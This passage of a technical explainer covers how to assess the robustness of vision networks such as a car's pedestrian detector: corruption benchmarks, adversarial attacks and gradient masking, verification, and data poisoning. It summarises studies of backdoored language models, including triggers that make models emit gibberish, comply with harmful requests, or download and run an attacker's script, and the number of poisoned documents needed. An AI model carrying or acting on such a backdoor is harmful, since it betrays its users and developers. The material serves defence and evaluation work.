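corruption error = 100 × (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Suppose a network gets 20%, 25%, 35%, 50% and 70% of images wrong as the fog thickens. These error rates add up to 200. If AlexNet's add up to 400, the network's corruption error for fog is 50, because its total is 50% of AlexNet's. The mean corruption error is the average of all 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, with corruption errors of 57 for brightness and 89 for frosted-glass blur.

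Both steps hide information that matters for driving. Summing over severities hides the 70% error rate in thick fog, where a driver most needs help. Averaging over corruptions gives frosted glass the same weight as fog, regardless of how often each occurs on the road.

A network may also score better mainly because it makes fewer errors on clean images. Suppose AlexNet got 40% of clean images and 80% of corrupted ones wrong, and a newer network got 24% and 64% wrong. The newer network's corruption error would be 80, yet corruption would raise both networks' error rates by the same 40 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative score, which first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images. The networks from AlexNet to ResNet had hardly improved by that measure.

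Large networks have since become much better at this test. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C score of 19.6 (lower is better) for a network with 7 billion parameters, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2. Dividing by AlexNet's error rates can only raise a score, so the network misclassifies at most about one in five corrupted images, compared with 11.6% of clean images.

It is unclear how much of this progress reflects greater robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on ImageNet-C's corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how a network handles corruptions it has not seen. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that networks now learn from vast collections of web images, which already contain plenty of blur, noise and compression. They designed six distortions that are very rare on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles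 of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines. The 58 networks they tested had similarly high scores on a simplified ImageNet-C, but their scores varied widely on the new test. The best still matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The strongest networks can therefore handle some unfamiliar distortions, but a high ImageNet-C score is weak evidence that a network can do so.

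Networks small enough to run with little computing power do much worse. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small transformers, sped up by reducing the number of image pieces they process, on two harder sets of corruptions at the highest severity. Their average accuracy was 47% to 51% on one set and 41% to 43% on the other. A carmaker therefore needs scores for the network that will run in the car, because the scores of a much larger related network are a poor guide to its performance.

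### Artificial and real weather

All these corruptions are computer-generated, and real fog may affect a network differently. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared artificial and real corruptions for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They trained the networks on Cityscapes, a set of ordinary street images, and tested them on artificially corrupted versions of those images and on photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. They then calculated how strongly the two sets of scores correlated across networks.

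| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruption is a reliable stand-in for real conditions when comparing networks. The average correlation partly supports this. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between networks in one score that the other score accounts for, which is 58% for the average but only 12% for fog and 7% for night. Artificial frost was a better guide to performance in real fog than artificial fog was, which suggests that a corruption can look realistic to a person without testing the right thing.

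A correlation also does not measure the level of performance. If every network lost twice as much accuracy in real fog as in artificial fog, the correlation could still be perfect, but the artificial test would understate the loss by half. Artificial weather is useful for discarding poor designs early, but the developer needs photographs taken at night and in fog to support a claim about how often the pedestrian detector misses people in those conditions.

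### Sensors that fail or that somebody blinds

A camera can lose rows of pixels, freeze on one frame or send corrupted data. Outsiders can also interfere with sensors. A strong lamp or laser can dazzle a camera, a radio transmitter can drown out a radar's echoes, and well-timed light pulses can make a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with a laser) register objects that are not there.

Some of these faults resemble the corruptions above, and networks handle them badly. One corruption in *Later Is Better* imitates bit errors in the image data. The small transformers got about 16% of those images right, far below their average for that set.

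For other sensor faults, the test should measure whether the system detects the fault and how quickly, rather than the network's accuracy, since no network can find a pedestrian in a black image. A frozen camera is harder to detect because every image it sends is sharp, and the network may label each one correctly while the car drives towards someone who appeared after the picture froze. Tests on separate images cannot reveal this problem, so the engineer has to freeze the video in a running system and check that it compares successive frames or their time stamps.

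Deliberate interference also undermines the argument for a second sensor, which assumes that the camera and the radar fail independently. An attacker can make both fail at once by dazzling the camera and jamming the radar. Tests of each sensor alone cannot show how the car behaves when both fail.

### The worst case and the typical case

Hendrycks and Dietterich measure average performance over a set of corruptions. Research on adversarial examples concerns performance under the worst input change within a limit. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) formally defines this worst-case measure and one between it and the average.

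Let f(x) be the network's answer for image x, and y the right answer. The network has worst-case robustness at x if f(x) = y and no image within distance ε of x gets a different answer. Its score is the share of test images for which this holds. Distance is most commonly measured as the largest change in any pixel, so ε = 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps.

Probabilistic robustness at an image x is the share of images within a given distance of x that the network classifies correctly. Mu and Lim describe a version in which a network passes at x if the share it misclassifies is no larger than a chosen tolerance. They object that the definition doesn't specify what the tolerance should be.

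A single-layer network shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose each input image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1. The network multiplies half of the values by 0.01 and the other half by −0.01, adds the results and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero. For one image, the total is 2.

Now let every pixel change by 0.03, about 8 brightness steps. Each change moves the total by 0.0003, up or down. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect on the total is

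0.0003 × √10,000 = 0.03

The total stays close to 2. An attacker who knows the weights can instead darken every pixel that has a positive weight and brighten every pixel that has a negative one. All the changes then push the same way, and the total falls by

0.0003 × 10,000 = 3

It drops to −1, and the network no longer detects the pedestrian. Random changes of this size would cause the same failure fewer than once in 10⁹⁰⁰ tries. The network's probabilistic robustness at this image is therefore 100% for any practical purpose, while its worst-case robustness is zero.

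The gap widens with the number of pixels, because the total effect of random changes grows with the square root of that number, while the effect of chosen changes grows in proportion to the number itself. With a million pixels and weights of 0.001, which keep the scores in their usual range, random noise still moves the total by about 0.03, but the chosen change moves it by 30. The attacker then needs to alter each pixel by only 0.002 on average, which is half a brightness step.

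Deep networks are not linear, but they often behave almost linearly over small changes to the input. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, traces the fast gradient sign method, which applies this calculation to deep networks, to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. The gap between random changes and attacks appears in real networks too. *PRBench* (2025) lists a network trained to resist attack that classified 61% of clean images correctly on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Its accuracy under attack was 24% to 28%, but its scores for random changes ranged from about 90% to 99%. The scores for random changes exceed its accuracy on clean images, so they can only refer to images it already classified correctly.

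### How to run an attack properly

An adversarial test begins with a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, what they may change and by how much, and what counts as success. A robustness score cannot be interpreted without these details. For the pedestrian detector, the threat model might be an attacker who has copied the weights from a car, can change every pixel by up to 8/255, and succeeds if the network misses the person.

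The basic attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a small random change to the input, then uses the gradient to move each pixel a short step in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel is now further than ε from its original value, the attack moves it back to that limit. It then repeats the step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use 40 such steps for most of their tests.

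Testing a network with any attack gives only an upper limit on its worst-case robustness, as Mu and Lim stress, since a better attack might succeed where that one failed. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), one CIFAR-10 network scored 86% on clean images, 60% under the weakest attack and 48% under the strongest combination of attacks.

AutoAttack, a standard suite by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, reduces this problem by running four attacks on each image. Two follow the gradients of different loss functions, and one searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients. It tries random square patches and keeps those that help the attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. When Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published defences in 2020, robust accuracy fell in all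 but one case, according to Talluri, and often by more than 10 percentage points.

RobustBench ranks defended networks using AutoAttack and also accepts adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. A fixed suite of attacks makes scores comparable, but developers may tune their defences to it, and a real attacker would not be limited to AutoAttack's four standard methods.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the scores of 186 networks from RobustBench. The table gives the most robust network in each category, along with the best clean accuracy any ordinary network has reached. In the second row, distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

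| Test set and limit | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary network, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

At least one stronger ImageNet result is missing from that collection. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a billion-parameter network on about a billion web images, and it reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

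Defending networks against attacks lowers their accuracy on ordinary images. The defended ImageNet networks in Bunzel's collection are on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images than undefended networks of the same design. A car using a defended network would be subject to this loss of accuracy on every journey, including the many on which nobody attacks.

Even the best scores are far from what a car needs. In the last row of the table, about one in five of the answers that were right on clean images become wrong under attack. The limit set earlier for the detector was one miss in 10,000 emergencies. Tracking and radar would compensate for some of those failures, but no listed network could meet that limit alone against an attacker able to make such changes.

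Accuracy under attack improves only slowly with larger networks and more data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predict that it will level off near 90% on CIFAR-10. Reaching that level with present methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs. In a small trial, people also got about 10% of the attacked images wrong, because the attack had changed them so much that the original label no longer fitted. The best score of 75.28% is therefore better compared with a ceiling of about 90% than with 100%.

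### Masked gradients

Adversarial tests most often mislead because of gradient masking, where the network's gradients are useless to the attack. Such a network looks robust but is as easy to fool as before.

The one-layer network shows how this can happen. Multiplying all its weights by 100 leaves every decision the same, and the same change of 0.03 per pixel still hides the pedestrian. But the total for the image is now 200, so the network puts the probability of the wrong answer at about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating point is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The computed gradient of the loss is then zero, so the attack never changes a pixel, and a careless tester would report perfect robustness.

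*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found this in practice, in networks that read marks on ballots. Some networks gave one answer a probability of exactly 1, and rounding reduced the gradients to zero. Attacking with a different loss function solved the problem.

A defence can also cause masking if it adds randomness or cleans the image before classifying it, which makes the gradient noisy or hard to calculate. Talluri describes defences that use an image generator to remove the attacker's changes. Their apparent robustness collapsed once researchers calculated the gradients correctly and tried enough random draws. RobustBench restricts the kinds of defence it ranks because many of those it excludes hinder gradient-based attacks without making the network much more robust.

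A few checks expose most cases. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) applies several of them:

- An attack without gradients should do no better than one with them. Two earlier defences failed this check.
- Many small steps should work better than a single large one.
- Accuracy should fall towards zero as ε grows, because a large enough change can turn any image into another.

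Passing these checks doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. Talluri cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks by correcting a subtler form of masking, in which one part of the loss dominates another. An assessor should therefore ask who attacked the network, how long they tried and whether they knew how the defence worked.

### What proof can add

Formal verification replaces the search for a harmful change with a proof that none exists. For the one-layer network, the proof takes one line. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the total cannot fall below

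2 − ε × (0.01 × 10,000) = 2 − 100ε

which stays positive as long as ε is below 0.02. No attacker within that limit can succeed, however clever.

Extra layers make this much harder, because a change to the image may switch some ReLU neurons between passing a number on and outputting zero. With 50 such neurons, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations to check. Verifiers can avoid checking them all by calculating a range of possible values for each neuron. But the ranges don't account for how neurons vary together, so they widen from layer to layer until the verifier can no longer rule out a wrong answer, even if the network is robust. Proofs therefore give a lower limit on worst-case robustness, while attacks give an upper limit. Mu and Lim note that a substantial gap often remains between the two.

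Another approach is to design the network so that its scores change only slowly as the image changes. If the right class leads by m, and the lead can shrink by at most L per unit of distance, the answer cannot change within a distance of m/L. *LipShiFT* (2025) presents a transformer that is certifiable in this way and tests it on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet images measure 64 × 64 pixels, and a high-definition camera frame has about 500 times as many pixels. The paper's attack tests allow a total distance of 36/255, which is about a third of a brightness step per colour value when spread evenly over a Tiny ImageNet picture.

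Verifiers can also have bugs, and Talluri cites a test suite that revealed some in three established verifiers. Each proof covers only inputs close to one image. If a network makes no errors on a test set, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate for new images, and even proofs around every image in the set would not lower that bound.

### Whether robustness carries over

No developer can test every disturbance, so it matters whether a network that handles one will also handle others. In early studies of natural corruptions described by Hendrycks and Dietterich, training on one kind of blur did not help enough with other kinds, and training on several kinds slightly lowered performance. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) draws the same lesson from that work but adds that pretraining on very large image collections improves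 robustness more broadly. Web-scale collections already contain many of the corruptions, so part of this broader robustness may come from networks having seen them during pretraining.

Robustness to one kind of attack carries over to some others. Wang and colleagues trained their network only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. It also beat the previous best results for networks trained that way by about 14 and 13 points against attacks that limit the total change, measured in two different ways. But these are all small pixel changes. Talluri reports a broader comparison of 16 defended networks under nine attacks at 20 strengths. Each network's accuracy under its worst attack was below random guessing, even where its average accuracy looked respectable.

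Defences against attacks can also help networks cope with some natural changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested one defence that had already failed against stronger attacks and found that it still made networks noticeably steadier under everyday changes such as slight noise or movement. In *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, training on attacked images helped ResNet-50 networks with changes to the structure of a picture but not with changes in its colours. The same study found that using ten times more training data lowered the success rate of its attacks by about 3.2% on average, while making the network ten times larger lowered it by about 13.4%. Some networks trained on carefully selected data did better than others trained on much larger collections.

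An assessor should therefore give a network credit only for the disturbances it was tested on and close relatives of them. Good scores on noise and pixel attacks are no evidence that it can handle fog or an unusual coat.

### Do tiny pixel changes matter?

In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected that research on adversarial examples had settled on a threat that few real attackers pose. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite them as wanting to change the problem so that it applies better to the real world. To alter every pixel of the pedestrian detector's input by a few brightness steps, an attacker needs access to the data between the camera and the network, and anyone with that access could substitute a recording of an empty road. An attacker outside the car has to change the scene, for instance with patterned clothing or an altered road sign, and has no reason to keep the change invisible.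 Neither attacker has to stay within the limit ε, although it makes the problem convenient to study.

Defenders of the tests answer that small changes reveal weaknesses that other tests miss. The arithmetic of the one-layer network supports them. Its decision depends on thousands of tiny contributions that can all be pushed the same way, and no amount of random noise would have exposed this weakness. RobustBench also lists uses outside security, such as better transfer to new tasks and robustness to unfamiliar changes, though the evidence only partly supports the claim about transfer. A poor score is good evidence that a network relies on fragile details, but it does not show that those details will ever cause an accident.

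In recent work, Mu and Lim propose measuring how common failures are around an image, with a statistical guarantee, because they think that attack scores and proofs both offer limited insight. The result is closer to a failure rate, but it applies to evenly spread random changes, which real cameras do not produce. A safety case therefore cannot use it as the failure rate for real camera images.

Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEFAR* that many tests change pixels in ways that may not be meaningful, and that developers should vary things a person would recognise. Their method starts with a requirement, for example that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in its lane. An image generator then changes one feature that should make no difference, such as the other vehicle's colour. A second model analyses the failures for common features,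 and the search continues with finer distinctions.

Changing the vehicle's colour to blue, green or teal repeatedly led to failures in one driving system, as did replacing the vehicle with a truck. Teal was not on the list of colours to try. In a network that finds large rocks in pictures from Mars rovers, the method exposed failures in dust storms, which were absent from the available data.

These findings are easier to act on than an AutoAttack score, because a developer can test the network on photographs of real teal cars. That test is necessary because the network may be reacting to oddities that the generator introduced. For the pedestrian detector, the same search could vary coats, umbrellas, wheelchairs and prams. If real photographs confirmed a failure, developers would know which group of people the car is more likely to miss.

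## Checking for poisoned training data

A network can pass every test for fog, noise and pixel attacks and still carry a fault that somebody planted before training began. Some attackers add noise or wrong labels to the training data to make the network err on ordinary inputs. Others create a backdoor with a trigger, like the yellow square that made the detector miss a pedestrian. Bit flips can also install a backdoor, but poisoning doesn't require access to the hardware that runs the network.

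Poisoning that causes errors on ordinary inputs is easier to catch than a backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) cites an experiment on networks that many users train together, in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data got one class misclassified 99% of the time. Any test set that includes that class would reveal the problem, but a backdoor shows up only when an input contains its trigger, which usually only the attacker knows.

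### The stop sign with a yellow square

Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data of a network that detects US traffic signs. They added copies of the training images with a small picture stuck on the sign, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

| Trigger on the sign | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Altered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | |
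| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The network with the flower backdoor scored slightly higher on ordinary signs than the clean network. The trigger also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Accuracy on each class can reveal more than average accuracy. The bomb backdoor cut accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer might notice that drop if they had a clean network for comparison, but few do.

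A backdoor can even raise the test score. Suppose an attacker slips 250 images into a collection before the developer sets aside a tenth of it for testing. About 25 of them end up in the test set with the attacker's labels. The backdoored network gives those same labels, so its answers are counted as correct.

### How much poison an attacker needs

In *BadNets*, the attacker controlled the whole training process, and in a test on handwritten digits, poisoned images made up 10% or more of the training set. Later work on language models found that an attack can succeed with far less poisoned data.

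Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and larger models got proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained the opening of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens (words or pieces of words).

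Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the 250 documents contain.

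Gibberish is a nuisance and easy to notice. Souly and colleagues also planted a more harmful backdoor, which made a model comply with dangerous requests, but they did this by poisoning the later fine-tuning stage. Here too the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training survives the further training developers do before release.

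Poisoning can also do harm without a trigger. A team at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published a study of medical misinformation in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with false claims about vaccines, spread over 2,000 articles, and harmful content in the output rose by 4.8%. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that models corrupted this way can still do well on common benchmarks. However, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) describes the attack as a simulation, and it measured what the models wrote, not harm to patients.

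In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models that type commands on a user's computer. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the initial training data and taught the models to download and run an attacker's script when they encountered a trigger, either a rare string of characters or an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. All later training was clean. The table shows how often the finished models issued the command to download and run the script.

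| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts issues the command. A score of 92.7% could therefore reflect a success rate of only 8% per attempt. Still, an attacker whose trigger turns up thousands of times needs only one success. On ordinary benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

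This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. The 250-document figure therefore holds for a simple behaviour measured straight after training, and a harmful action that has to survive later training seems to take many more. None of these studies shows how many street scenes it would take to poison a pedestrian detector.

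Planted text also has to get into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments posted on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text:

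0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data, or about 6,300 if they skipped pages without comments. But the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may well be too few.

### Reading a sample by hand

The obvious check is to read some of the data. Suppose 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned and an inspector reads 10,000 at random. The chance of finding at least one is

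1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22%

An inspector who reads 10,000 documents from a training set of 10 million will probably find nothing, even if the set contains the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed. By the rule of three, a clean sample of that size shows only that at most 0.03% of the documents are poisoned, which could be 3,000 of them. To have a 95% chance of finding one of the 250, the inspector would have to read 120,000 documents. At a minute each, that would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person.

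The calculation also depends on the inspector recognising poison on sight. Random gibberish is easy to spot, but the most effective poisoned documents in Hu and colleagues' study were ordinary technical prose, such as a programmer's note mentioning that a certain path now runs a certain install command.

### Tracing where the data came from

A developer can reduce the risk by controlling who can add data. A carmaker that trains its detector on pictures from its own test cars can record who collected and labelled each one. It can also store a digital fingerprint of every file, so that any later change can be detected. These records do not prove that a picture was labelled honestly. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

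Even trusted websites can contain poisoned text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues suggest removing user comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find recent additions.

Provenance checks are hardest when a developer starts from someone else's trained network, because the original data may be unavailable. Retraining the last layers for a new task does not make such a network safe. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US sign network on clean Swedish signs. It classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than a network retrained from one without a backdoor, but only 61.6% of signs with the yellow square that triggers the backdoor.

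### Screening for examples that stand out

Software can search all the training data for examples that differ from the rest of their class. One way is to train the network, record its activations for every image with a given label, such as "speed limit", and look for a separate cluster. Poisoned images can be expected to form one, since *BadNets* found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored network that became active only when the trigger was present.

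Screening fails when the poison resembles good data. Graf and colleagues found that the usual quality filters passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with natural comments, so the filters hardly distinguished between them. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the planted false claims. For images, checking labels against pictures is not enough, because *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) describes a backdoor that needs no false labels.

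Even a good filter may only force the attacker to plant more documents. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for an attack and the filter catches 99% of those planted, the attacker has to plant 25,000. That is a real obstacle for someone bribing a contractor, but a smaller one for someone whose software posts comments automatically.

Deleting every unusual image also removes legitimate ones. In a collection of street scenes, for example, people in wheelchairs or unusual coats stand out, and a detector trained without them is more likely to miss them. Someone therefore has to look at the flagged images before they are deleted.

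### Searching the trained network for a trigger

If the data are unavailable or too numerous to check, the developer can examine the finished network. Trigger inversion looks for a pattern that could serve as a trigger. For each class, software searches for the smallest pattern δ such that

f(x + δ) = that class, for nearly all sample images x.

This search looks for a single pattern that works on nearly all images, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack only needs a change that works on one. In a network without a backdoor, such a pattern usually has to be large. If a few yellow pixels are enough to make the network classify almost any street scene as "empty road", it probably has a backdoor.

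The largest trial of this method was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Competing teams wrote detectors, and the organisers ran them on networks the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) scores the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The best trigger searches scored 0.91 to 0.93 in the first four rounds on image classifiers, and 0.96 and 0.93 in two rounds on object-detection networks. In a round on network traffic, the only trigger search listed scored 0.71.

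An AUC of 0.93 is a strong contest result, but it is less useful to a buyer when backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored networks and raises a false alarm on 10% of clean ones. If half the networks are backdoored, nine alarms in ten are correct. If one in 1,000 is backdoored, which may still be too high an estimate for networks on the market, fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate further, and the investigator can test the pattern that the search found.

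The search assumes a small, consistent trigger. It can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same class or when the trigger looks like normal content. Detectors can also miss weak backdoors. Four detectors had perfect scores on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time, but on 12 models with less reliable triggers, their scores varied widely and the worst was close to chance. Detectors tuned to one round often did badly on networks from another, so good results on known attacks are weak evidence that a detector will catch new ones.

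Checks for poisoning can also flag networks that nobody has poisoned. Reese and colleagues call these cases "natural trojans". For example, a network that has nearly always seen cows on grass may come to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Such a result is a false alarm for someone looking for sabotage, but for someone approving a pedestrian detector, missing people when a small pattern is present is a defect whether or not anyone caused it deliberately.

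### Pruning and retraining on clean data

When a developer suspects a backdoor but cannot replace the network, the usual remedies are pruning and fine-tuning. Shafique and colleagues list both as countermeasures. If a backdoor sits in dormant neurons, as they argue, pruning those neurons should remove it and leave normal behaviour intact.

In practice the neurons do not separate so neatly. In a TrojAI test on image classifiers, a simple form of weight pruning left 24% of triggered attacks working. After pruning, accuracy on ordinary images was 71% for networks with a backdoor and 51% for those without one. A more elaborate method, which compares a network's activations with those for 300 reference images and corrects them, left 7% of attacks working and kept accuracy at 96% or more. But its designers trained it on 288 networks, half of them with known backdoors of one general type, and a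 real attacker may use a different type.

The evidence on whether fine-tuning removes backdoors is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's language. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests made over 90% of triggered attacks succeed, but that later training on clean human preferences deactivated the backdoor. When Hu and colleagues trained their models on preference data from the same public dataset, the attack success rate fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%.

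A plausible explanation is that clean training removes a backdoor only when it includes examples of the behaviour that the backdoor changes. The preference data consist largely of harmful requests with better and worse answers, so they are directly relevant to a backdoor that turns off refusals, but they contain little about installing software on a computer.

Model size does not reliably predict how much poisoning affects a model either. Hu and colleagues' attack was stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another that needed no trigger, and found that fine-tuning removed more of it in larger models. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning raised the share of answers favouring the chosen brand by 19 percentage points before fine-tuning and by less than 3 afterwards.

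For the pedestrian detector, the most relevant clean images would be correctly labelled pictures of people carrying yellow squares, but a developer can collect those only after learning what the trigger is. Otherwise, a network that performs well after fine-tuning may just not have been shown the trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved. If the original data are sound, training a new network from them is safer than repairing the old one.

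### Planted examples and honest mistakes

People who label images also make mistakes, usually far more than an attacker would need to plant. Most of these mistakes do much less harm per image because they have nothing in common. Suppose labellers mark 2% of pedestrians as empty road at random. Nothing in the pictures predicts which ones are mislabelled, and there are 98 correct labels for every two wrong ones, so the network learns to report a pedestrian. But if 250 images show a person with a yellow square and are all labelled "empty road", the square predicts the wrong label perfectly. The network can then learn to report empty road when the square is present, even though the 250 images are a tiny share of the data.

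Accidental labelling mistakes are as dangerous as deliberate poisoning when they follow a pattern. If labellers working quickly tend to overlook people sitting on the kerb at night, the network learns to overlook them too. Tracing the data to a trusted source does not help, because no attacker is involved. The remedy is to have a second person label a sample independently, with extra attention to rare groups and poor light. The two sets of labels can then be compared to find the kinds of image on which they disagree.

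### How wrong test labels limit a benchmark

Mistakes in the test labels limit how low a failure rate the test can establish. Suppose the network's true error rate on the question "is there a pedestrian?" is t, a share e of the test labels is wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. The network and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the measured error rate is

t(1 − e) + e(1 − t)

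If 1% of labels are wrong, a network that errs once in 10,000 images has a measured error rate of 1.01%, and one that errs ten times as often measures 1.10%. On 50,000 images, the first network disagrees with the labels about 505 times and the second about 549 times. Such counts vary by chance by about 22 either way, and few developers know the share of wrong labels precisely enough to subtract it.

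Experts can feasibly re-examine the 505 disagreements, and doing so corrects most of the errors in the measurement. But it cannot find images on which the network and the label are wrong in the same way. Such images are rare if the network's mistakes are independent of the labellers', but may be common if the same labellers prepared the training and test sets, because the network has then learned their labelling habits.

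If labellers overlook one pedestrian in 1,000 and the network has learned to overlook the same ones, a test on labelled recordings could show no misses. The true miss rate would still be ten times the detector's limit of one in 10,000. Staged trials avoid this problem because the engineers know where they put each person. For recorded scenes, the developer needs labels from a source other than the camera image, such as lidar measurements taken at the same moment.

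## Choosing protections and testing them against every threat

Many protections run alongside the network in the car and must share the time available for each image. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) cites an estimate that a self-driving car must process each camera image within 33 milliseconds. YOLOv5, an object detector released in 2020, took 25.5 milliseconds. That leaves 7.5 milliseconds for all the protections together, or about 29% of YOLOv5's own running time.

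### Repeating or checking the calculation

Duplication runs the same network on two chips and compares the outputs. If they differ, at least one chip has made an error, but the comparison does not show which one, so the car has to recalculate or use a fallback. With three chips, two healthy ones can outvote a faulty one. Running the network twice on one chip saves hardware, but it takes 51 milliseconds per image, which misses the deadline, and it may not expose a permanent defect.

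Chen and colleagues call triplication prohibitively expensive, citing cars and industrial robots, where the cost per unit matters. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) notes that triplication also uses more energy and chip area, and proposes training the network to tolerate faults instead. By contrast, two more chips might add little to the price of a hospital scanner.

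Checksums are cheaper because they check a calculation without repeating it. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs x by a grid of weights W to get outputs y. Adding up each column of W gives one number cⱼ per input, and if the arithmetic is right,

y₁ + y₂ + … = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

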